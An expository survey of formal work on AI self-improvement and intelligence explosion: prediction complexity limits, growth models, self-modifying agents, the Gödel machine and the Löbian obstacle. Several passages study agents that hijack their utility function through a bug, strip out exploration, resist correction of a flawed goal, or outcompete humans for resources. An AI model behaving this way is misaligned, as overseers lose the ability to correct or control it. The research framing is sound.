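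Both priors predict well in deterministic environments that a program can compute in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. In these environments, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions. But in the worst case, the algorithm for computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, and the one for the variant takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^*n*).

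No algorithm can approximate either prior closely in polynomial time on every sequence. If one could, another program could use it to print a sequence that is the opposite of its prediction at every step, also in polynomial time. The prior would have to predict this sequence with few mistakes, yet it would be wrong at every step.

This proof depends on a sequence designed to defeat the predictor. Filan and colleagues show that predicting with Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. The search can stop early because one quick program already accounts for much of the weight. But the computing time in their proof includes a constant factor of 2 to the power of twice the program's length, about 10^30 for a 50-bit program, so even an easy sequence takes too long to predict if the only way to find its program is to try them all.

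### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a computable predictor must be complex to be powerful, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg says a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. For any predictor, a slightly longer program can run it and print the opposite of each prediction. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 500 bits, and any predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. Legg also shows that some predictors of roughly this complexity can learn all of those sequences.

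Beyond a certain *n*, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it described. That program would describe the predictor in far fewer than *n* bits, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and formal system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The results also apply to reinforcement learners, since they have to predict their rewards.

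Legg's theorem does not rule out a takeoff caused by one short, powerful algorithm, because the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. By the 300th bit, that limit is about 10^90 steps, far more than any computer could perform.

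The simple predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps. After only 100 bits of data, this takes more than 10^60 steps. A short algorithm can therefore be very general, but this one is far too slow to use. Legg adds that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time. Every predictor, however much time it has, fails to predict some sequence that takes only slightly more time to compute than the predictor itself.

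### Shortcuts that the worst cases leave open

The factor 2^*l* in computation is specific to Hutter's algorithm, and nobody has shown that it applies to every good approximation. Filan and colleagues and Legg prove limits for all algorithms, but their proofs depend on sequences that do the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts. A method can avoid those limits if it is good only at the kinds of environment it is used in.

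Brains are evidence that methods faster than exhaustive search exist. A child learns to talk without testing 2^100 programs. Neural networks don't try every program either, since training improves them through many small adjustments. Both exploit regularities in the world, for example that similar situations usually call for similar actions. This does not always work. For instance, nobody knows of a regularity that makes RSA keys easy to factor on ordinary computers.

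*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* raises the possibility that evolution used enormous computing power to put information into our genes that guides human reasoning. A short algorithm might take far too long to find the same information. Brains therefore show that general competence can run on little computing power, but not that little is needed to discover it. If discovery takes far more computing power than use, capability could jump when a search succeeds.

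The proofs are strong evidence against a takeoff in which people only give an exhaustive search more hardware, though a small increase in program length might still bring a very large increase in capability. For approximations that use learned shortcuts, the proofs rule out only a method that needs little computing power and performs well in every quickly computable environment. A takeoff needs a method that works well in the real world, and none of these theorems limits how steeply such a method's capability could rise with computing power.

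## Growth models of self-improving machines

The proofs don't establish how steeply a practical approximation's capability would rise with computing power. To build a growth model, a researcher assumes an answer, decides how much each gain speeds up the next, and calculates the pace of a takeoff. *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall, 2013) calls a model published by Ray Solomonoff arguably the first formal model of this kind. Solomonoff also invented the universal prior, but his growth model doesn't use it.

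### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposes that machines have reached human level in computer science and that people buy more of them every year. His model has two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx\qquad\qquad\frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac$$

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is yearly spending, and at *R* = 1 a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Cheaper computing makes the community grow faster, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff estimated that human researchers alone halved the price of computing every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the equations gives

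$$\frac{dc}{dt}=R+\frac{A}{2}\left(c^2-1\right)$$

Once *c* is large, a community twice the size grows about four times as fast, and *c* becomes infinite at a finite date, the "infinity point". Solomonoff puts that point 4.6 years after the start for *R* = 1, 11.1 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity point by only 17 years. Most of the growth comes at the end. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point, and a hundred times only about six weeks before.

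In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year would then correspond to *R* = 0.1. That date covered only the hardware, and the software needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take from 1 to 50 years. Hardware has improved faster than he assumed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which halves the price every 1.7 years. At that rate, his equation reaches infinity after about 6 years instead of 11.

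Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity. When one appears in science, he writes, it usually means that the equations no longer hold. The price of computing had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years was very likely.

His result depends on the premise that each halving of the price takes no more research than the one before. If each halving instead took twice as much research as the last, then with the same starting point and *R* = 0.1, the community would be only about 3.8 times its original size after 11 years. It would keep doubling about every five years and never reach infinity.

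### A general growth equation

Let *x* now stand for the effective computing power of a self-improving system, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power. A general model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=k\,x^{1+p}$$

The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and *p* sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling *x* multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^*p*. If *p* is zero, the system grows by the same percentage every year. A positive *p* means that each gain raises the percentage, and a negative *p* means that each gain lowers it. Starting from *x* = 1, the solution is

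$$x(t)=(1-pkt)^{-1/p}\quad(p\neq 0),\qquad x(t)=e^{kt}\quad(p=0)$$

For positive *p*, the bracketed expression reaches zero at time 1/(*pk*), and *x* becomes infinite. For negative *p*, *x* grows like a power of time. Solomonoff's equation behaves like the case *p* = 1 once the community is large. The table uses *k* = 0.5 per year.

| Years | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
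| 2 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

A takeoff can be sudden without a positive *p*. If *p* is zero and *x* doubles every month, *x* grows a thousandfold in ten months. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.01, by contrast, *x* takes 200 years to become infinite.

The models so far treat capability as proportional to effective computing power. Genewein and colleagues consider it equally possible that exponential growth in computing power yields only linear growth in capability, as it does for program length in AIXItl. Setting capability to 1 + ln *x* models this and keeps its starting value at 1. After four years, capability is 2.4 for *p* = −0.5 and 3 for *p* = 0, where *x* grows exponentially and capability linearly. For *p* = 0.5, capability still becomes infinite at year four, but it is only about 8 at 3.9 years, 16 a day before the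 end and 38 a second before. If physical limits stopped *x* at a million, capability would stop just below 15.

The logarithm has a much stronger effect if it also applies inside the loop, so that the pace of research depends on capability instead of raw computing power. The growth equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 + ln *x*)^*p*. After four years, *x* is 4.6 for *p* = −0.5, 7.4 for *p* = 0 and about 20 for *p* = 0.5. It now reaches infinity in a finite time only if *p* is greater than 1, so shallow returns to compute prevent runaway growth in this model unless the feedback is very strong.

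### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He considers how extra computing power would affect software minds living in a virtual world. If it speeds up the whole world, they notice no difference. If it speeds up only the minds, they can think longer about each observation, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

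The extra computing power could also go into more minds, as it does in Solomonoff's model. No individual would then become more intelligent. The society might, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and the quality of the result. Solomonoff, who like Hutter offers no measurements, argued by contrast in an afterthought to his paper that a machine *n* times as large should do much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts could share everything, whereas human scientists communicate through the narrow channel of speech.

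People outside the virtual world could record events there and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random symbols. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without insiders or outsiders observing one. If the virtual world also kept converting matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with it for resources, and he expects they could do little except flee.

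A speed explosion alone could still be a sudden takeoff from the perspective of people outside the system. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a human-level system running a thousand times faster than a person. It would finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, but its laboratory experiments would be no faster.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses it does, since nobody can improve on a perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play would take more computing power than anyone will have. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. On the alternative scale 1/(1 − *I*), the program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and infinity when it is 1. The infinity comes from the choice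 of scale, and Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess.

AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, so intelligence on that scale has a limit. This appears to rule out an explosion, but Hutter doubts that it does. Among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or holds power, much as split seconds decide a race, though he admits the analogy is weak. No one knows where humans stand on the scale, either. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but cannot rule it out. If they are far below it, a bounded rise could still look like an explosion.

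### Chalmers's argument and McDermott's objection

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to turn the case for an intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, barring "defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision to stop, AI will exist within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

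David Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on extendible methods. A method of building intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* notes that ordinary programming seems to qualify, because all known software seems improvable. If people build AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it, and the extended method will produce AI+.

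The computer scientist Drew McDermott challenged this step using complexity theory. The full title of his report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott 2012), states that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as finding a delivery route that visits every town within a given distance. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, no amount of self-improvement will produce a program that solves every NP problem in polynomial time.

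Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion in Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), think McDermott's definition demands too much. Muehlhauser gave their reply in the LessWrong thread *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*. The definition requires the program at each stage to solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a given size in an NP-complete class, which contains the hardest problems in NP. An intelligence explosion doesn't require that. A machine could plan deliveries far better than people do and still fail on routes designed to be hard.

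The reply succeeds because McDermott's premise is about worst cases, as are the proofs that use sequences designed to defeat a predictor, and humans are no better at worst cases than machines are. But the reply only answers an objection and gives no reason to expect large improvements on ordinary problems.

McDermott (2012), *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, also objects that a series of ever smaller improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, points out that he had stipulated a minimum size for each improvement. He adds that he needs extendible methods only to get slightly beyond human level. The rise from AI+ to AI++ depends on a separate premise, the proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design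 intelligent systems.

This is the premise that matters for takeoff, and the stipulated minimum doesn't make it true. The thesis also doesn't determine the speed of takeoff, since a 10% gain in each generation is sudden if a generation takes a day and slow if it takes a decade. Chalmers reaches infinity within four years by adding a speed explosion. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, so the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years are up, the machines are about a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

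### Yudkowsky and Hanson on where improvements come from

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges and a later technical report in which Yudkowsky identifies the central issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system can invest its thinking in faster computers, larger brains or better algorithms, all of which produce more thinking to invest. The returns from each round of investment determine *k* and *p* in the growth equation.

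Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that helped it build better tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools require thousands of small insights, not just a few key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

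When a system's research is divided into many small tasks, a breakthrough in one of them has a limited effect on the overall pace. Suppose the research consists of 100 tasks that take equal time. Making one task ten times faster raises the overall pace by less than 1%. To double the pace, the system has to speed up at least half of the tasks.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The tools helped Engelbart's engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own algorithms would improve the system making the improvements. He thinks the same difference explains why human brains transformed the world and Engelbart's team did not. Yudkowsky assumes that returns stay high once the whole loop runs inside one system, while Hanson assumes that no single system contains enough of the loop's parts.

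Some evidence supports Hanson's picture. According to Genewein and colleagues, the gains in algorithmic efficiency over the past decade came largely from many incremental changes and much less from a few breakthroughs. But those small changes added up to about a threefold improvement a year, so progress through small steps need not be slow. A large population of AI researchers might also supply thousands of small insights quickly.

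Hanson allows that the whole economy could take off suddenly, even if no single project does. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that economic output doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If superhuman machines caused a similar change, Hanson argues, the economy might double every month or even every week. At one doubling a week, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

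### Thorstad's critique of accelerating growth

The singularity hypothesis, as the philosopher David Thorstad states it, is that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2024, he argues that the hypothesis depends on implausible growth assumptions and that Chalmers's defence of it fails.

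Under the equation with *p* = 0.5, the percentage growth rate must rise about 32-fold as *x* rises a thousandfold, and a thousandfold as *x* rises a millionfold. Throughout that range, new ideas must not become much harder to find, and no slower process, such as building chips or running experiments, can hold up the rest. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, also call sustained hyperbolic growth (growth with a positive *p*) a strong assumption. They note that in finite systems, friction usually bends the growth curve into an S long before it nears infinity.

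Thorstad's argument therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a long period of acceleration, but it has less force against predictions of a short one. In the worked example with *p* = 0.5, *x* rises from 16 to 1,000 in about ten months, and a limit at 1,000 would come too late to make that rise gradual. The argument also does not rule out a takeoff at a constant but very high growth rate, which needs no acceleration. To exclude both, a critic has to show that growth would slow before machines were far beyond human level.

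### What AIXI theory supplies and what people have to measure

AIXI theory supplies the premise that intelligence on the Legg-Hutter scale has a maximum. It also gives some support to the premise that improvement need not stop at a fixed level below that maximum. Hall argues that because Solomonoff induction can find any regularity in a sequence of symbols, no theorem can set a fixed ceiling on its approximations. He calls this result only suggestive because Solomonoff induction itself is incomputable. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, the early self-improving programs that came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, did stall. For exhaustive search, AIXI theory also supplies the conversion from computing power to program length.

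None of the theorems gives *k* or *p* for a method that uses learned shortcuts. The theorems also don't determine whether research gets harder as it advances, how many separate parts have to improve, or how far humans are below the maximum. These are facts about particular machines and the world, so people have to measure them.

In principle, *p* can be estimated from how the percentage growth rate changes as *x* grows. When *x* has quadrupled, the rate will have doubled if *p* is 0.5, stayed the same if *p* is zero, and halved if *p* is −0.5. Early measurements may not be enough to distinguish these cases, since after the first year in the worked example the highest value of *x* is only 14% above the lowest. The scale of the graph also matters, because exponential growth looks explosive on a linear scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. To judge how strong the feedback is, researchers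 therefore need to know how much AI systems speed up the next round of research, as well as how well they score on tests.

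## Formal results on agents that modify themselves

The growth models assume a system that improves itself, but AIXI has nothing to gain from better code. An approximation could gain a great deal, but it first has to learn that some of its actions change its own machinery. Theorists have proved a fair amount about which rewrites such an agent would choose, but almost nothing about how much more capable those rewrites would make it.

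### Can an agent built on AIXI learn that it is a computer?

AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment, and it plans by expectimax search on the assumption that it will choose all its later actions in the same way. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) compare this arrangement to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They point out that neither AIXI nor AIXItl, the version with limits on time and program length, can predict that people will update its code.

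Critics who deny that AIXI is an ideal agent illustrate their objection with a game. A robot called Rob starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob scores the value of whatever the robots in the left cell are carrying. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob to collect only if Rob first commits to dropping its own. Omega checks this by reading the first eight registers of Rob's memory, which must contain a simple program that drops the cargo and then waits. A short program written for the game does this and collects the $100. AIXItl can never do so, however often it replays the game, because it controls only the register for its next action, and its own program occupies the rest.

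In a second game, Omega doesn't read any code but defects whenever it detects heat from Rob's processor. If both robots cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if Omega defects, both get 1. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation, so Rob should stop calculating and cooperate. But AIXItl runs its whole search at every step, so it always gives off heat and gets 1.

AIXI's defenders reply that any uninformed agent would fail the first game, and that the short program wins only because its programmer knew the rules. They add that an agent that could overwrite all its registers would probably replace itself with something useless before it learned what Omega wanted, and replaying the game doesn't help an agent that has erased itself. The critics answer with the narrower claim that AIXItl can't produce the winning behaviour in this world even by accident, although it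 is supposed to do at least as well as any agent that can justify its estimates within the same limits.

The game refutes a claim about AIXItl's optimality, but the objection is also right that any approximation that experiments on its own code faces a danger.

The defenders also propose rewiring the robot so that AIXItl outputs a program that takes over for a while, after which a backup restores AIXItl. Such a robot could win the game. But if the backup always works, AIXItl's own algorithm never improves, as a self-improvement loop requires. Without the backup, the agent may no longer be AIXItl after one step, and the theorems about AIXItl would then not apply to it.

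It is less clear whether AIXI could learn about its body by observation. Some programs in its mixture simulate a robot that computes something close to AIXI. They can also describe a world in which AIXI's output stops having any effect and a successor takes over. Such programs are long, so they start with little weight, and the evidence that would favour them arrives only after the modification, too late to guide the decision. Designers of an approximation can avoid this problem by building in information about which computer it runs on and how its code works.

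### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment in stages. First, the agent's program outputs both an action and the program that will act next, within fixed limits on time and memory. Next, the environment may alter that program before it runs, as in the pair's earlier work on self-modification. Finally, the environment itself computes the agent, just as the physical world runs a real computer. The value of a history is then

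$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the agent's entire state at time *t*, and ρ gives the probability that the environment produces that state. The function *u* scores the history so far, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight given to time *t*. Unlike AIXI's equation, this one has no maximum inside the sum, because the environment determines everything that happens after the start. The only choice is the initial program, which can be any program up to a given length.

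For example, the agent might be a pattern of cells in a grid where simple rules update every cell at each step. It scores 1 for each step in which one part of it, its "heart", stays intact. Other patterns drift across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern may have to detect and avoid them.

A starting program that later rewrites itself well, or builds itself better hardware, gets a higher value in this framework. The framework therefore allows self-improvement, but its equation only defines the best starting program, without giving a way to find it or determining how fast it would improve. Orseau and Ring also note that no reinforcement learner can match every other in all such worlds, even in the long run, because an environment can detect one agent's code and reward only the others.

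### Which agents keep their goals

An agent that can rewrite itself might change its goal as well as its methods. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action also selects their next policy or their next utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

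Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring, and each reward counts 90% as much as the one before. The table shows the total value that three kinds of agent would calculate for the rewards from the next move onwards.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Use the bug |
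|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for changed behaviour | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, because a successor that didn't care about winning would win less often. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy will also act optimally for its original goal. This strengthens a result in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which covers an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value.

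Agents designed on the assumption that their actions can't change the agents themselves are typically what Everitt and colleagues call "ignorant". An approximation that inherits AIXI's separation from the world would therefore have no reason to look for better code, even if it could install it. A designer who wanted a self-improvement loop would need a "realistic" agent, which takes the effects of modifying itself into account.

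However, the theorem for realistic agents doesn't show that the loop would lead to improvement. It assumes the agent starts with an optimal policy, so no rewrite can raise its expected score. An approximation starts with a flawed policy and may misjudge what a rewrite will do. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent may remove any exploration its designers added, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The first rewrite could therefore remove the repairs that make universal agents asymptotically optimal. The agent would also resist attempts to correct a badly specified goal.

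### Rewriting only after a proof

An approximation could guard against bad rewrites by requiring a proof first, as the Gödel machine does (Schmidhuber 2003, *Gödel Machines*). The machine's initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any existing method, including AIXItl. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the software, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The search produces programs that would rewrite the machine's code, each paired with a candidate proof. If the proof shows that running the program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged, the machine runs it. The rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

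Schmidhuber proves that this rule allows a rewrite only if the machine has a valid proof that switching now beats waiting for anything the search could still produce. The machine therefore doesn't simply accept the first small improvement it finds, because if it leaves its code as it is, the search continues and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that meets this condition globally optimal, but the guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent and holds only for the given axioms, utility function and search method.

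Some useful rewrites need only a short proof. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts out as AIXItl in a world where pressing a lever brings the maximum reward. A short proof shows that it should abandon AIXItl's enormous set-up phase and start pressing. In another, a machine with 100 years to live proves that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher, which ends its self-improvement.

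The first rewrite may take a very long time to find. The machine uses a form of Levin search to test programs that generate proofs. Suppose the shortest program that succeeds has 20 instructions, drawn from a set of 32, and needs a million steps. Its share of the computing time is 32^(−20), or about 10^(−30), so the search can take around 10^36 steps, which is as slow as AIXItl choosing a single action in the earlier example. If the designers supply theorems that reduce the program to five instructions, the search takes only about 3 × 10^13 steps, a fraction of a second on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second. A first rewrite that improved the proof searcher could also make later rewrites much faster to find. No theorem establishes how many useful rewrites exist or how much each would gain.

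The machine must also ignore some good rewrites because it can't prove they are useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limited time and memory prevent the machine from finding many other proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either.

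Testing is more useful than this reply suggests. Engineers regularly adopt changes that perform well in trials, without proof that they will help. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" worked similarly. It let a learner modify itself, periodically checked whether reward was coming in faster, and undid the changes that had not been followed by faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but he left open how to build a practical one, whereas he had already used the older method to solve a complex task. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests instead of proofs.

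### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent that demands proofs has particular trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse an agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in some formal theory *T* that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. The trouble arises when the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design with a better suggester and an equally safe default.

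The successor will either take its default action, which loses nothing, or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. In the second case, the original agent has to infer that the action is at least as good from the fact that *T* proves it. The original agent can't check each proof in advance, since the successor will find them later, so it needs a general principle that whatever *T* proves is true.

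Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. Writing □φ for "φ has a proof in *T*", the theorem states:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. If *T* included the general principle that whatever it proves is true, it could prove everything, even that 0 = 1. The agent could then prove that any action was at least as good as the default. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this the Löbian obstacle.

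Too much trust can also stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting is safe, and it reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. It also affects a system that uses probabilities in place of proofs.

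One partial solution uses a sequence of theories. *T*<sub>0</sub> is standard set theory, and each later theory adds the principle that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent using *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor using *T*<sub>6</sub>, and so on down to *T*<sub>0</sub>, after which the same argument can't justify another rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because it allows only seven rewrites. This limit is a weak constraint on takeoff, since the designers could start at *T*<sub>100</sub>. A hundred rewrites that each raised performance by 10% would multiply it about 14,000-fold.

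A second solution removes the limit for some goals. Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next sound for a restricted class of statements, such as "at every future step, the AI has not destroyed the world". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites whose safety it can express in this form.

The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, because it can't show that a successor using the same axioms is consistent. It also can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving its code alone. If its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" anything and might happen to choose the best possible policy, and the machine can't rule this out.

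Other researchers have tried to weaken the demand for proof or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them in response to new arguments. According to the paper, such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it.

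The obstacle from Löb's theorem limits how far an agent can guarantee that its rewrites are safe, but it doesn't prevent self-improvement. A system that installs whatever scores best on a set of tests doesn't need to prove anything about its successor, so the theorem could delay a cautious agent without delaying a reckless one.

### Reflective oracles and embedded universal agents

Self-reference also causes trouble when an agent tries to predict another agent like itself. The theorem that bounds AIXI's prediction errors requires the true environment to be in AIXI's mixture, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. An environment that contains a second AIXI is incomputable, so it isn't in the class the mixture covers. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the best agent for the larger class may again fall outside it.

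Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions like "does this program print 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answers are consistent.

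With a reflective oracle, theorists can define a class of environments that includes agents that plan optimally for that same class. Jan Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive guesses converge to the oracle's answers. The result gives no bound on how long this takes, so the oracle is not a practical algorithm.

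*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, uses reflective oracles to put the agent inside its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent predicts both, just as Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two identical copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. In standard game theory, each should defect. An embedded agent can recognise that its copy will probably make the same choice, so it can expect a better result from cooperating.

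Unlike AIXI's universes, the universes in this framework can include changes to the agent's own learning process. But the idealised agent uses a reflective oracle and a mixture that includes all computable universes, so no computer can run it exactly. A practical version would also need a simplified model of itself. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, a complete self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

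Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their theory could serve as a model for current AI agents, which also predict actions and observations together. The convergence guarantee applies to those predictions if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. The guarantee doesn't imply any rate of self-improvement, since it could also hold for an agent that correctly predicted that it would never improve.

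## Experiments with MC-AIXI-CTW, the first working approximation

MC-AIXI-CTW ran on a workstation in 2009, whereas no computer can run the idealised agents of reflective-oracle theory. It replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with an average over simple prediction trees, a method called context tree weighting (CTW). It also samples possible futures at random (the Monte Carlo, or "MC", part) instead of doing the full expectimax search. The agent learned to play eight small games near-optimally without being given the rules. More experience and more search generally improved its play, but in one game it earned no useful reward until the search was large enough.

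### Predicting the next bit

The agent works with bits. In noughts and crosses, each cycle takes 4 bits for the agent's action, 18 for the board it then sees and 3 for the reward. The agent predicts the board and reward bits one at a time, each from the bits just before it, which are the context. For every context, it counts how often a zero and a one have followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule gives the probability that the next bit is a one:

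$$P(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

In a new context, each outcome has a probability of one half. After three ones and one zero, the probability of a one is 3.5/5 = 0.7. After thirty ones and ten zeros, it is 0.744, close to the observed share of ones, 0.75.

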